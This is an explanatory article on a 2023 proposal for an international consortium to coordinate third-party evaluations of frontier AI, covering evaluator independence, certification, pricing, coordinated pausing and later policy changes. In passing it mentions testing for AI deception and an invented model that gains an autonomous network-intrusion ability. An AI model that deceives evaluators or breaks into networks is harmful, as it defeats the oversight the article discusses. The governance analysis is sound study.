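# The 2023 proposal by Gruetzemacher and co-authors for an international consortium for AI risk evaluations

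## The 2023 paper and the problems it set out to solve

In October 2023, a group of researchers proposed an international consortium for AI risk evaluations to coordinate the testing of the most capable AI systems. Nobody has created it under that plan. Its members would have included both the companies that build such systems and the outside organisations that test them. The consortium would have decided which systems needed the closest scrutiny, approved the testers, written standards based on their findings, and organised a joint response when a test found something dangerous, but it would not have run tests itself.

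Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed the consortium in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. Lead author Ross Gruetzemacher teaches business analytics at Wichita State University and directs the Transformative Futures Institute, according to *Ross Gruetzemacher*, his profile page at CSER, the Cambridge research centre where he is an affiliate. The nonprofit institute supported the work. The group posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 22 October 2023 and revised versions on 25 October and 6 November.

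Between the second and third versions, on 1 and 2 November, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. One of the summit's aims was to explore joint work on evaluating models' capabilities and on new standards, which Apollo Research welcomed in *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). In December, a shorter version of the proposal, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), appeared at SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It identified the same problems and proposed the same solution, but its abstract no longer mentioned a coordinated response to dangerous findings.

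### What counts as an evaluation, and as a risk

An AI evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI system can do or what risks it poses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues contrast it with testing in the engineering sense, which checks a product against a specification and an intended purpose. They remark that developers of general-purpose AI often ignore both. They also contrast it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that yields a score. Developers can end up optimising a system for the benchmark instead of the task behind it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, and it is one reason the authors preferred human testers for large-scale risks. Much of this human testing is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave dangerously in order to find its weaknesses.

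A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI system and is neither its developer nor a regulator. A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems of its time, and nobody, including its developer, fully knows its abilities yet. In 2023, frontier systems included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.

The consortium's scope depends mostly on the term "societal-scale". A societal-scale risk is a risk that AI will cause sufficiently widespread harm to large social systems, such as finance, or to nations and other large groups. War, economic damage and human rights violations can all qualify, but driverless car crashes do not, because each crash harms only a few people. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) used the same concept in a later survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. They sorted 18 scenarios into seven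 classes (economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential) and deliberately did not separate near-term from long-term harms.

The proposed remit is much broader than most developers had in mind. Anthropic's policy from the same autumn covered catastrophic risks, which it defined as those causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The phrase "widespread enough" sets no such threshold. A consortium with this remit would need evaluators for algorithmic discrimination as well as biological weapons, and someone in it would have to decide which risks were salient enough to test for.

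### Six evaluators, and who they knew

The authors listed six third-party evaluators as of September 2023, including ARC Evals, a nonprofit team that has since become METR; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models; Scale AI, a company with a commercial testing platform; and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They judged that only RAND had a strong record of objective and robust research, and wrote that the others had strong ties to the developers whose systems they tested.

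They expected such ties to do harm mainly by influencing what evaluators choose to test. An evaluator close to a large AI company may give low priority to the risk that AI concentrates economic and political power, since that company would benefit. Evaluators might also, on purpose or not, favour tests that make a system look safe, which the authors call evaluation gaming. They argue from incentives and cite no case in which such a tie changed a finding. They concede in a footnote that ties are hard to avoid, because the few people with the necessary skills tend to know each other.

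Limited access further reduced the number of people who could evaluate models. OpenAI had a programme for outside researchers, but its admission process was opaque, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no such programme. Researchers at Google DeepMind had suggested that developers are best placed to evaluate capabilities, with minimal outside involvement, partly because unreleased systems contain novel components. Gruetzemacher and colleagues replied that states let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency into far more sensitive places. That example shows that outsiders can inspect secret technology, but not that companies would agree to inspection without treaties like those the nuclear inspectors rely on.

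METR, the former ARC team, has since announced about $38 million in philanthropic funding for a joint project with RAND, including about $17 million for METR (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Scale AI became the first independent evaluator for the US government's AI Safety Institute, although the 2023 authors had doubted that its platform tested for societal-scale risks. Donor funding and government work make evaluators less dependent on developers, but do not give them access to unreleased models.

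That access still comes from the developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) found that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays and what the public learns. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. This goes well beyond anything offered in 2023, but Kalkar and colleagues already report tension over what the embedded evaluators may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns, in nearly the same terms as the 2023 paper, that assessors who need a developer's goodwill to see its next model may avoid findings that would lose them that access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's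 access, notes or records can undermine the assessment.

The definition of independence in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) helps show what the 2023 diagnosis left out. It requires freedom of judgement, but also the means to run and repeat the tests and the institutional continuity to keep doing so. By that standard, even RAND's good record would show only part of what independence requires.

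### Why more evaluators would not be enough

Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that adding evaluators to address the shortage could make things worse without coordination, by setting off a race to the bottom. Suppose a law requires every advanced system to pass an evaluation by an accredited organisation before release, and developers choose the organisation. Developers would favour the least demanding evaluators, which offer the same certificate for less trouble, and the worst evaluators would end up dominating the market.

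The authors also describe how this process reinforces itself. An evaluator who loses business by finding risks scrutinises less and interprets ambiguous results more favourably. Fewer discoveries make scrutiny look unnecessary, so investment in methods falls, and so does the ability to find risks. People also come to expect development to go smoothly, so anyone who does find a risk faces a greater social penalty. Evaluation may become a token effort, in which evaluators publicise minor risks that slow nobody down. Countries can also compete by loosening their rules, because lax rules attract AI companies while much of the harm falls abroad.

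The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it in 2023 was indirect. Gruetzemacher and co-authors cite press reports that Facebook suppressed research on its own harms and that Google forced out a researcher over a critical article. Both cases concern staff inside companies, not competing evaluators. By late 2026 the precondition was clearly in place, as Kalkar and colleagues describe companies hurrying to sign agreements with evaluators of their own choosing. It is hard to tell whether standards have dropped as a result, because the standards themselves are still so unsettled. As a remedy, Gruetzemacher and co-authors proposed that the consortium, not the developer, assign evaluators.

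Uncoordinated evaluators also waste effort. Half of them might study deception while none studied the concentration of power or an AI system's ability to plan far ahead, or they might crowd into whichever risks yield results fastest. Some repetition is useful because a young science needs independent checks, so the authors wanted at least one organisation working on every salient risk and enough capacity to test every system that needed it. They also worried that recruitment by single companies, such as OpenAI's for its network of outside red teamers, could draw volunteers towards one developer's products. Kalkar and colleagues complain of a similar imbalance in plans for independent verification, which they say concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and offer little on everyday harms from AI in use.

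Evaluators also struggled to learn from one another's tests. In 2023 they had no public forum for reporting a flawed method or a dangerous ability, so they relied on personal contacts, academic papers or a search through masses of preprints. Legislators had no impartial authority to consult, and the field had no shared definitions or standard format for reporting results. A few months later, *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) described four schools of AI testing, with roots in engineering, machine-learning benchmarks, cybersecurity and cognitive psychology, which did not agree on what "evaluation" meant.

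Others have made more visible progress on this problem than on the rest. Leading evaluators formed their own network, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced along with a new standard for independent evaluations. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, still complained that a lack of technical standards made assessors' results hard to compare. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an international network of government institutes had completed its first guidance on best practice, written with third-party evaluators in mind. AISI (2026) does not indicate that anyone must follow the guidance.

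The last two gaps on the 2023 list concerned how to respond to dangerous findings and whether there would be enough evaluators. If an evaluator found a dangerous ability, there was no agreed procedure for who should act, or how. Other researchers had proposed that developers pause together, but hardly anyone had worked out the mechanism. There might also be too few evaluators to keep up with the number of new systems. The authors cited a forecast that within 18 months some organisations would have the computing power to train systems up to a hundred times larger than GPT-4. Larger systems need more rigorous evaluation, and cheaper chips would let more organisations build them. Later publications support the concern about capacity. Open Philanthropy, a funder of safety research, warned in 2025 that evaluators already faced serious limits on access, and cited an international scientific report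 which found that companies were deploying models faster than anyone could evaluate their risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers may struggle to find qualified assessors at all.

### A hub with three jobs

Gruetzemacher and colleagues traced most of these troubles to a lack of coordination, and they pictured the consortium as a hub between developers, evaluators and regulators. The saving is easy to count. Take 5 developers, 6 evaluators and 10 regulators (the numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper). If each organisation deals directly with every organisation in the other two groups, the number of links is

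5 × 6 + 5 × 10 + 6 × 10 = 30 + 50 + 60 = 140.

If each party deals only with the hub, there are 5 + 6 + 10 = 21 links. A seventh evaluator would add 15 links without the hub and one with it.

The count somewhat overstates the hub's advantage. Evaluators still have to work closely with developers to test anything, and if those 30 links stay, the total is 51. Many of the 140 links would also be little used in practice. The authors warn that a consortium might only add another layer of communication and so make coordination harder, and note that some experts would rather have governments do the testing in-house.

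Gruetzemacher and co-authors gave the consortium three objectives. It would act as an intermediary among evaluators, developers, governments and others, such as academics and civil society groups, and coordinate the response to dangerous findings. It would set standards and put them into practice quickly, with as little bureaucracy as possible. It would also advise regulators on building their own capacity to assess risk and on checking the competence of evaluators, whom it would certify for that purpose. The first and third objectives are in tension, since developers would belong to a body that advises their regulators. The authors recognized that the consortium could become a lobby, and suggested that members with a conflict of interest might have only a passive role.

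### The plan of action and what became of it

The paper ends with six steps for creating the consortium. The group would first collect feedback from AI researchers, think tanks and potential stakeholders, continue research on similar organisations, and hold a workshop with experts and future stakeholders. It would then assemble a new team to turn the feedback into a detailed plan, and would seek funding for that plan. The last step was to form the consortium, with an advisory board, a board of directors and an executive team, after which evaluators would join and begin work. If support was limited, the authors were willing to start with a trial involving a few evaluators and at least one frontier developer, or with standards alone.

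As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the group held the workshop, raised the money or founded the consortium. In the February 2024 paper, a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited the consortium paper for its idea of matching the intensity of testing to a system's risk and size. But they recommended one or more American national centres of excellence instead of an international body, with a computing cluster cut off from outside networks where researchers could study developers' models securely. They also asked NIST to gather stakeholders' views and draw up a roadmap, which is similar to the early steps of the 2023 plan but with a government agency in charge.

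The 2024 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues offers some support for an international approach. More than half of the 400 registered US voters and of the 120 AI experts who took part wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs to manage the risks of advanced AI. About 26% of the voters and 15% of the experts would have left the task to technology companies. The researchers had written to 8,000 experts, so the expert results may reflect who answers such surveys more than opinion across the field. The question also did not mention a consortium with developers among its members.

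## How AI systems would be sorted, tested and acted on

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed that developers apply to the consortium before training a new model. The consortium would then decide how closely evaluators needed to watch the training. It would use the danger levels from a policy that Anthropic had published a month before the paper.

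### The safety levels of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out how capable a system the company was prepared to develop before it would stop. It graded systems by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale of catastrophic risk loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels. GPT-4 and Claude 2 would presumably both have been at ASL-2. The policy's main rule was that a developer must test every system at level n for warning signs of level n + 1, so the developer had to define those signs before training a level-n system. In October 2023 Anthropic had not yet defined the signs of ASL-4, but it had promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

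This rule covers only dangers that people have anticipated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected that some dangerous abilities would become apparent only once a system had them, so their procedure adds an open-ended search for unknown abilities and a response when one is found.

### Frontier and fringe

The consortium would class each proposed system as frontier or fringe. A fringe system is an advanced system behind the frontier that still needs rigorous testing with proven methods. The main criterion would be scale, above all the amount of computation used in training. Other factors could also count, and the consortium would update its criteria often. The authors did not propose a number for the threshold.

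An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose the frontier has reached ASL-3, and a company applies to train a model named Heron. It plans to run 10,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), with each chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The training would take

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

If the consortium sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, Heron is a frontier system. Evaluators red-team it continuously while it trains, looking for the warning signs of ASL-4 and for dangerous abilities that nobody has predicted. A second company applies to train Wren, which needs only 5 × 10²⁴ operations and is therefore a fringe system. Wren must pass equally strict tests for known dangers, but evaluators don't have to search it continuously for unknown ones, because they did that when systems of its size were at the frontier.

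Separating frontier from fringe systems would save scarce expertise, since fringe systems are cheaper to train and could greatly outnumber frontier ones. When the first ASL-4 system appears, the consortium would reclassify every system of Heron's size as fringe and move its continuous search to the new frontier.

### What a dangerous finding would set off

Halfway through Heron's training, evaluators discover that it can break into outside computer networks without human help. The consortium's first job is to alert other developers and evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare this with the way security researchers share news of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. The comparison works well for the speed of the alert but less well for the remedy. A software maker can usually write a patch, but there may be no quick fix for an ability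 that comes with scale. The alert could also show a careless rival what is possible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that evaluators might need both private and public channels, because security and transparency conflict.

The next step is a coordinated risk response, in which developers act together. The best-developed version at the time was *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In their scheme, a developer that finds a dangerous ability pauses work on the system, and other developers pause work on any system that may have the same ability. The pause can cover training, evaluation or deployment. In the Heron case, a rival training a model of similar size and design would also pause, even if nobody had yet found the ability in that model. Work resumes when adequate safety measures are in place.

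Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in what would make a reluctant developer stop:

- Developers pause voluntarily, and public pressure is the only sanction.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under set conditions.
- Several developers use the same auditor, and all agree to pause if any one model fails its tests.
- The law requires developers to run evaluations and to pause if they find dangerous abilities.

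An agreement among competitors to pause work could breach antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett considered a serious obstacle. Only a legal requirement to pause would bind a developer that had not agreed to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues endorsed the general idea of pausing but argued that the response should not be limited to it.

The finding also leads the consortium to turn the evaluators' work on Heron into a standard test for network break-ins. Every new system has to take it, including fringe systems such as Wren. The founding members would have agreed on the first standards by consensus, but later standards would come out of the evaluations. If regulators were willing to defer to the consortium, a new standard could take effect without a full bureaucratic review. Gruetzemacher and co-authors thought standards for reporting results might be needed even sooner than standards for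 the tests, because Anthropic had already had trouble working with outside evaluators.

The proposal's main precedent for setting standards quickly was the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association of public and private teams that handle cyberattacks and other security incidents. Gruetzemacher and co-authors chose it because cybersecurity changes so quickly that FIRST has to adopt standards promptly. They noted that the World Wide Web Consortium also sets standards effectively, but typically with less urgency. They gave no figures for how long FIRST takes, so the example supports the aim of setting standards quickly but is weaker evidence that the consortium could do so. The incentives also differ, because incident-response teams mostly defend against outside attackers, whereas a new standard from the consortium could delay a member's own product.

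### Where the sorting could fail

AI Safety Levels classify systems by danger, while the line between frontier and fringe depends mostly on size. A smaller system can be as dangerous as a larger one, because better algorithms let a developer get the same abilities from less computation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which three times the computation, used three times as efficiently, increases effective scale ninefold. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match Heron two years later with about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer than Wren needed.

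Reclassifying old frontier systems makes this worse. A developer that spent Heron's full budget two years later would get a model equivalent to one trained with 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations at the old efficiency. By then the consortium might have moved all systems of Heron's size into the fringe class, so nobody would be continuously searching the new model for unknown abilities. The consortium would have to identify it using the unspecified "other factors". By October 2024, Anthropic had moved away from raw size and tied its full assessments to a fourfold rise in effective computation or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training.

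Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, raises a similar problem. It usually takes little computation but can change what a model will do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not know whether a fine-tuned frontier model should count as frontier or fringe, and left the question for later work. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Meta tested whether its openly released model Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but the results were weak evidence about the real risk because the tests did not account for users removing the model's safeguards, which they can do cheaply through fine-tuning.

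If Heron's developer had released the model openly before anyone found the break-in ability, a pause could not have recalled the copies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted the consortium to be able to evaluate open projects, but did not think it should be responsible for making every developer come forward. Some open projects, and states that train models in secret, might never apply. For these cases, the researchers looked to other measures, such as controls on computing power, which they admitted still needed much work.

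Standards can also fall behind the systems they govern. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list this among the ways the consortium might fail, because rules written for older systems could be irrelevant to the most pressing risks. Paskov and colleagues argue that rigid standards could even do harm in such a young field. For example, test questions can leak into training data, which makes results less reliable over time. The continuous search would produce new tests for frontier systems, but somebody would have to keep updating the tests for fringe systems, which would be much more numerous.

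The biggest gap is that the authors never say who could order a pause, although the consortium would coordinate the response to a dangerous finding. Governments could make evaluation a condition of deployment, but Heron showed its dangerous ability earlier, during training. If Heron's rival refused to stop, the consortium could do little more than withhold its approval. The authors feared that the consortium might become a standards body that could not enforce anything, and acknowledged that a national organisation would have more power.

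### What became of the levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic has since dropped most of the system of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on which the procedure was based. In October 2024 it stopped applying ASLs to models and kept the term for sets of safeguards. It also replaced fixed tests, which it thought could miss new risks, with a requirement to argue that a model was still far enough from each dangerous threshold. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define tests for the next level in advance, because dangerous abilities did not fall naturally into discrete levels. In version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, ASLs describe only the safeguards that Anthropic already uses. For future systems, it prefers to specify what a developer should be able to show about the risk.

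Without a level n + 1 to look for, evaluators have no event that would move Heron into the fringe class. The consortium could instead use a separate threshold for each ability, but those are also hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

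The promise to pause lasted longer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The next version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Firstpost, the company cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update so far.

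Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Coordinated pausing was meant to solve much the same problem.

Anthropic has replaced its old promise with narrower ones that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or that come with AI roughly doubling the pace of progress. If Anthropic clearly has the lead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses that lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its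 own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a situation in which a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is where a joint pause would matter most. The company says it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

The same document recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough. Anthropic suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do this through voluntary schemes until governments arrange it. This is close to the role the 2023 proposal set out for the consortium.

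### Joint action by late 2026

Developers have agreed on parts of this procedure. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, an arrangement similar to the consortium's alert. On 29 September 2026 the heads of five companies and OpenAI's president signed a two-page accord with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Mascellino does not list a joint pause among the measures. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though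 Trump called it morally binding.

Two months later Anthropic held back a model on its own. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company announced a six-week delay to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In the Heron case, pausing release alone would have let training continue.

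In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks developers need to slow down, and he proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would give a government the authority that the 2023 proposal left unassigned, at least over developers within its jurisdiction.

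## How evaluators would be chosen, certified and paid

The procedure for Heron, the invented frontier model, only works if evaluators look hard for dangers and report what they find. An evaluator that depends on Heron's developer for future work has reasons to search less thoroughly or withhold findings. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* therefore proposes that the consortium, rather than the developer, choose the evaluators.

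The consortium would divide the tests for each frontier system among evaluators according to their strengths. Several organisations would examine the same system, because the authors thought that no single one could yet evaluate it completely and reliably. Each would then write a report recommending approval or rejection. The paper has no rule for resolving disagreements between evaluators.

### What a free choice does to standards

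Suppose the law requires Heron to pass an evaluation, and two evaluators each offer one for $1 million. Granite finds a dangerous ability in 80% of the models that have one, and Willow in 30%. A quarter of new models have such an ability, and each finding costs the developer $40 million in delays. (All these numbers are invented.) The developer's expected cost, in millions of dollars, is

Granite: 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 × 40 = 9

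Willow: 1 + 0.25 × 0.3 × 40 = 4.

The developer saves $5 million by hiring Willow instead of Granite and gets the same right to release Heron. Granite loses the job because it is good at evaluating, and it can win the next one by becoming more like Willow.

Missed dangers may also cost the developer money, for example through lawsuits. Granite misses a danger in 5% of all models and Willow in 17.5%, so the developer would prefer Granite if it expected to pay more than $40 million for each missed danger. However, much of the damage from societal-scale risks may fall on other people.

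If the consortium assigns the evaluator Granite to the developer Heron, Heron cannot save money by switching evaluators, and Granite does not lose work by finding problems. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives some support for the concern about evaluators' incentives. It compares audits of algorithms with audits of companies' environmental and social records, and warns that conflicts of interest can lower the quality of both.

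Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention a looser arrangement in which accredited evaluators compete in a market. If developers could choose freely among them, Willow would keep winning business as long as it kept its accreditation.

### Fixed prices and anonymous reports

If evaluators can choose their own specialties, they may all choose the same risk. The consortium would therefore set the fee for each type of frontier evaluation. If no evaluator offered to test for the risk of concentration of power at $1 million, the consortium could raise the fee until one did.

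The authors call this price fixing and concede in a footnote that it could be illegal. American antitrust law also applies to nonprofits, so they suggest the consortium might need an exception. They also suggest that regulators or developers could mandate the prices. Regulators look like the safer choice, since developers would be competitors agreeing on what to pay their suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund under separate management, which would ease antitrust concerns about competitors combining their money but would not by itself make fixed prices legal.

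The consortium might also hide evaluators' names from developers, so that evaluators could reject a system without risking future work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that this was realistic. Evaluators might have to keep their specialities secret, and many of them know the developers' staff. Certification would make anonymity harder to keep. If only three organisations may test for biological risks, the developer has a one-in-three chance of guessing who wrote the report. The embedded evaluators that companies promised in 2026 could not be anonymous, because they work alongside the developer's staff.

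### Would scarce certificates raise quality?

Under the 2023 proposal, panels of experts without conflicts of interest would certify evaluators for particular risks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The best evaluators would receive a higher grade of accreditation and be reserved for frontier systems. Commercial platforms such as Scale AI's would probably not qualify for that grade but could test fringe systems. The consortium would issue a limited number of certificates for each risk, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected competition for them to reward better methods and prevent a race to the bottom.

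An incentive like this is necessary because assignment gives Granite no reason to search hard. Suppose the fixed fee is $1 million, a thorough evaluation costs Granite $600,000 and a cursory one costs $200,000. With five evaluations a year, Granite makes $2 million by being thorough and $4 million by cutting corners. If losing its certificate would cost Granite $6 million, or three years of profit from thorough work, cutting corners becomes unprofitable when it raises the yearly risk of losing the certificate by more than about 33 percentage points.

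The panel must therefore be able to recognise cursory work. This is feasible for known dangers, where the panel can repeat a test, but much harder for the open-ended search that frontier systems need, because a report that found nothing looks the same whether or not the evaluator searched properly. Gruetzemacher and co-authors acknowledge that such work is hard to accredit. Even for ordinary tests, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to measure reliably what assessors want to measure.

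The panel could have a second evaluator test every model. Suppose thorough work finds 80% of dangers, cursory work finds 30%, and one evaluator's misses are independent of the other's. The chance that a thorough partner finds something Granite missed is then

0.25 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 14% if Granite cuts corners

0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4% if Granite is thorough.

Over five evaluations, an evaluator who cuts corners has about a 53% chance of at least one embarrassing miss, compared with 18% for a careful one. Because the gap is only about 35 percentage points, a panel that removed everyone who missed something would barely deter cheating, and it would also remove nearly one in five careful evaluators each year. If the partner cuts corners too, the corner-cutter's chance of embarrassment in each evaluation drops from 14% to about 5%, so the panel could hardly distinguish a field where everyone is careless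 from one where everyone is careful.

Competition can therefore raise quality as long as most evaluators are already good, and most of the benefit comes from the double testing, which the authors also wanted. Limiting the number of certificates helps mainly by making each one worth keeping, but it restricts the supply of evaluators, which the authors feared would be too small. If there were more frontier systems than certified evaluators could handle, the consortium would bring in academics. Fixed prices are also hard to reconcile with the authors' claim that a market would give evaluators an incentive to offer the lowest cost.

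A certificate for each risk would also need to specify how deeply an evaluator looks. A two-week test of a finished model and continuous checks for deliberate deception can both assess the risk of cyberattacks, but they justify very different levels of confidence.

### Regulatory markets and two precedents

The paper builds on regulatory markets, an idea that legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out in 2023. As AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes it, developers must pay private regulators for oversight, and the government licenses those regulators and holds them accountable for safety. The idea is attractive because private specialists understand the technology better than civil servants do and can change their methods faster.

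Gruetzemacher and colleagues added a second intermediary, so that the regulator would deal with the consortium, the consortium with the evaluators, and the evaluators with the developer. A government could refuse to let a developer deploy a model until certified evaluators had tested it, and could ask for several evaluators and several kinds of certificate. The drawback is that the regulator's information about the developer would pass through two intermediaries, and the regulator would have to trust the consortium's judgement of the evaluators as well as the evaluators' judgement of the model.

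Gruetzemacher and co-authors offer two existing bodies as precedents. One is the Geosynthetic Institute, which deals with geotextiles, the fabrics that engineers use to stabilise or drain soil. Its members include manufacturers, testing laboratories, consultants, universities and government bodies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers. It writes specifications and has separate branches for research, education, information, product certification and laboratory accreditation. The authors suggest the consortium could copy this structure and have a research branch work on methodological problems that profit-making companies neglect.

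The consortium would certify evaluators and leave the AI risk evaluations to them. By contrast, Quality Assurance International, which certifies organic food under the rules of several governments, inspects farms itself. Its power comes from granting, withholding or revoking a label.

Both examples show that a private body whose members or customers come from industry can certify products that governments care about. They are weaker evidence for the harder parts of the proposal. A laboratory can test a fabric's strength against a specification, but nobody can write a specification for AI abilities that nobody has predicted. The paper's account of the two bodies also mentions no limit on the number of testers and no prices fixed to attract them to neglected work. Gruetzemacher and co-authors also point out that a country can keep falsely labelled food out of its shops even if its neighbour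 doesn't, but an unsafe AI system that another country allows can still harm it.

### Members, money and capture

Developers and evaluators could both join the consortium, but perhaps only members without a real or apparent conflict of interest would make decisions and write standards. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude most of the people who know how to do evaluations, because developers have a stake in the results and evaluators have a stake in the fees, the certificates and the standards the consortium would judge them by.

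The paper leaves open how the consortium would be funded. Developers could pay fees to evaluators, who would pass some of the money to the consortium as dues or licence fees. Governments could subsidise the consortium, but might then threaten to cut the subsidy when they disliked a decision. The consortium could also combine public and private money.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are most interested in CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model. Its member states contribute according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. The paper reports that larger contributors have sometimes sought influence in proportion to their payments and have mostly failed. Member states decide CERN's budget and general aims, while its scientists have substantial control over daily operations. A consortium could similarly charge the largest developers the most without giving them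 more votes. But CERN's member states want the research they fund, whereas a developer might be paying for evaluations that find problems with its own product. The paper also cites research consortia that failed after losing a member they depended on too heavily.

Both AI developers and certified evaluators could capture the consortium. Leading developers might take part only to shape the tests in their own interest, or to learn from others while contributing little. Certified evaluators would profit from keeping newcomers out, and the limit on certificates would strengthen that incentive. To guard against capture, Gruetzemacher and co-authors propose a governing body that includes policymakers, academics and risk experts. They acknowledge that the consortium might struggle to pay such people, since AI companies and evaluators also want to hire them.

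### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have since begun writing their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations, founded and chaired by the nonprofit Transluce. Transluce's *Governance* dates the forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. The standard bars developers from controlling an evaluator's organisation or finances and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

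On 18 September 2026 the Forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Two co-authors of the consortium paper, José Hernández-Orallo and Kevin Frazier, signed it in a personal capacity, as did the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
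- Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods and findings, apart from limited redactions, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- The company does not retaliate, and evaluators can count on funding even after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors.

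Several of these aims match those of the 2023 proposal, including the use of multiple evaluators and protection for those who report unfavorable findings. But the letter calls for openness instead of anonymity, lets the company choose the evaluator, and does not have evaluators formally recommend whether to approve or reject a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

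The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the Forum's members are too close to the industry to count as independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces their funding to charities whose billionaire donors also invest in AI companies, and describes staff who move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies had the same ties to their environmental inspectors.

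Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the AEF-1 standard covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. He reports that one evaluator in an assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, while the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. He cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR apparently told readers more than the checklist required.

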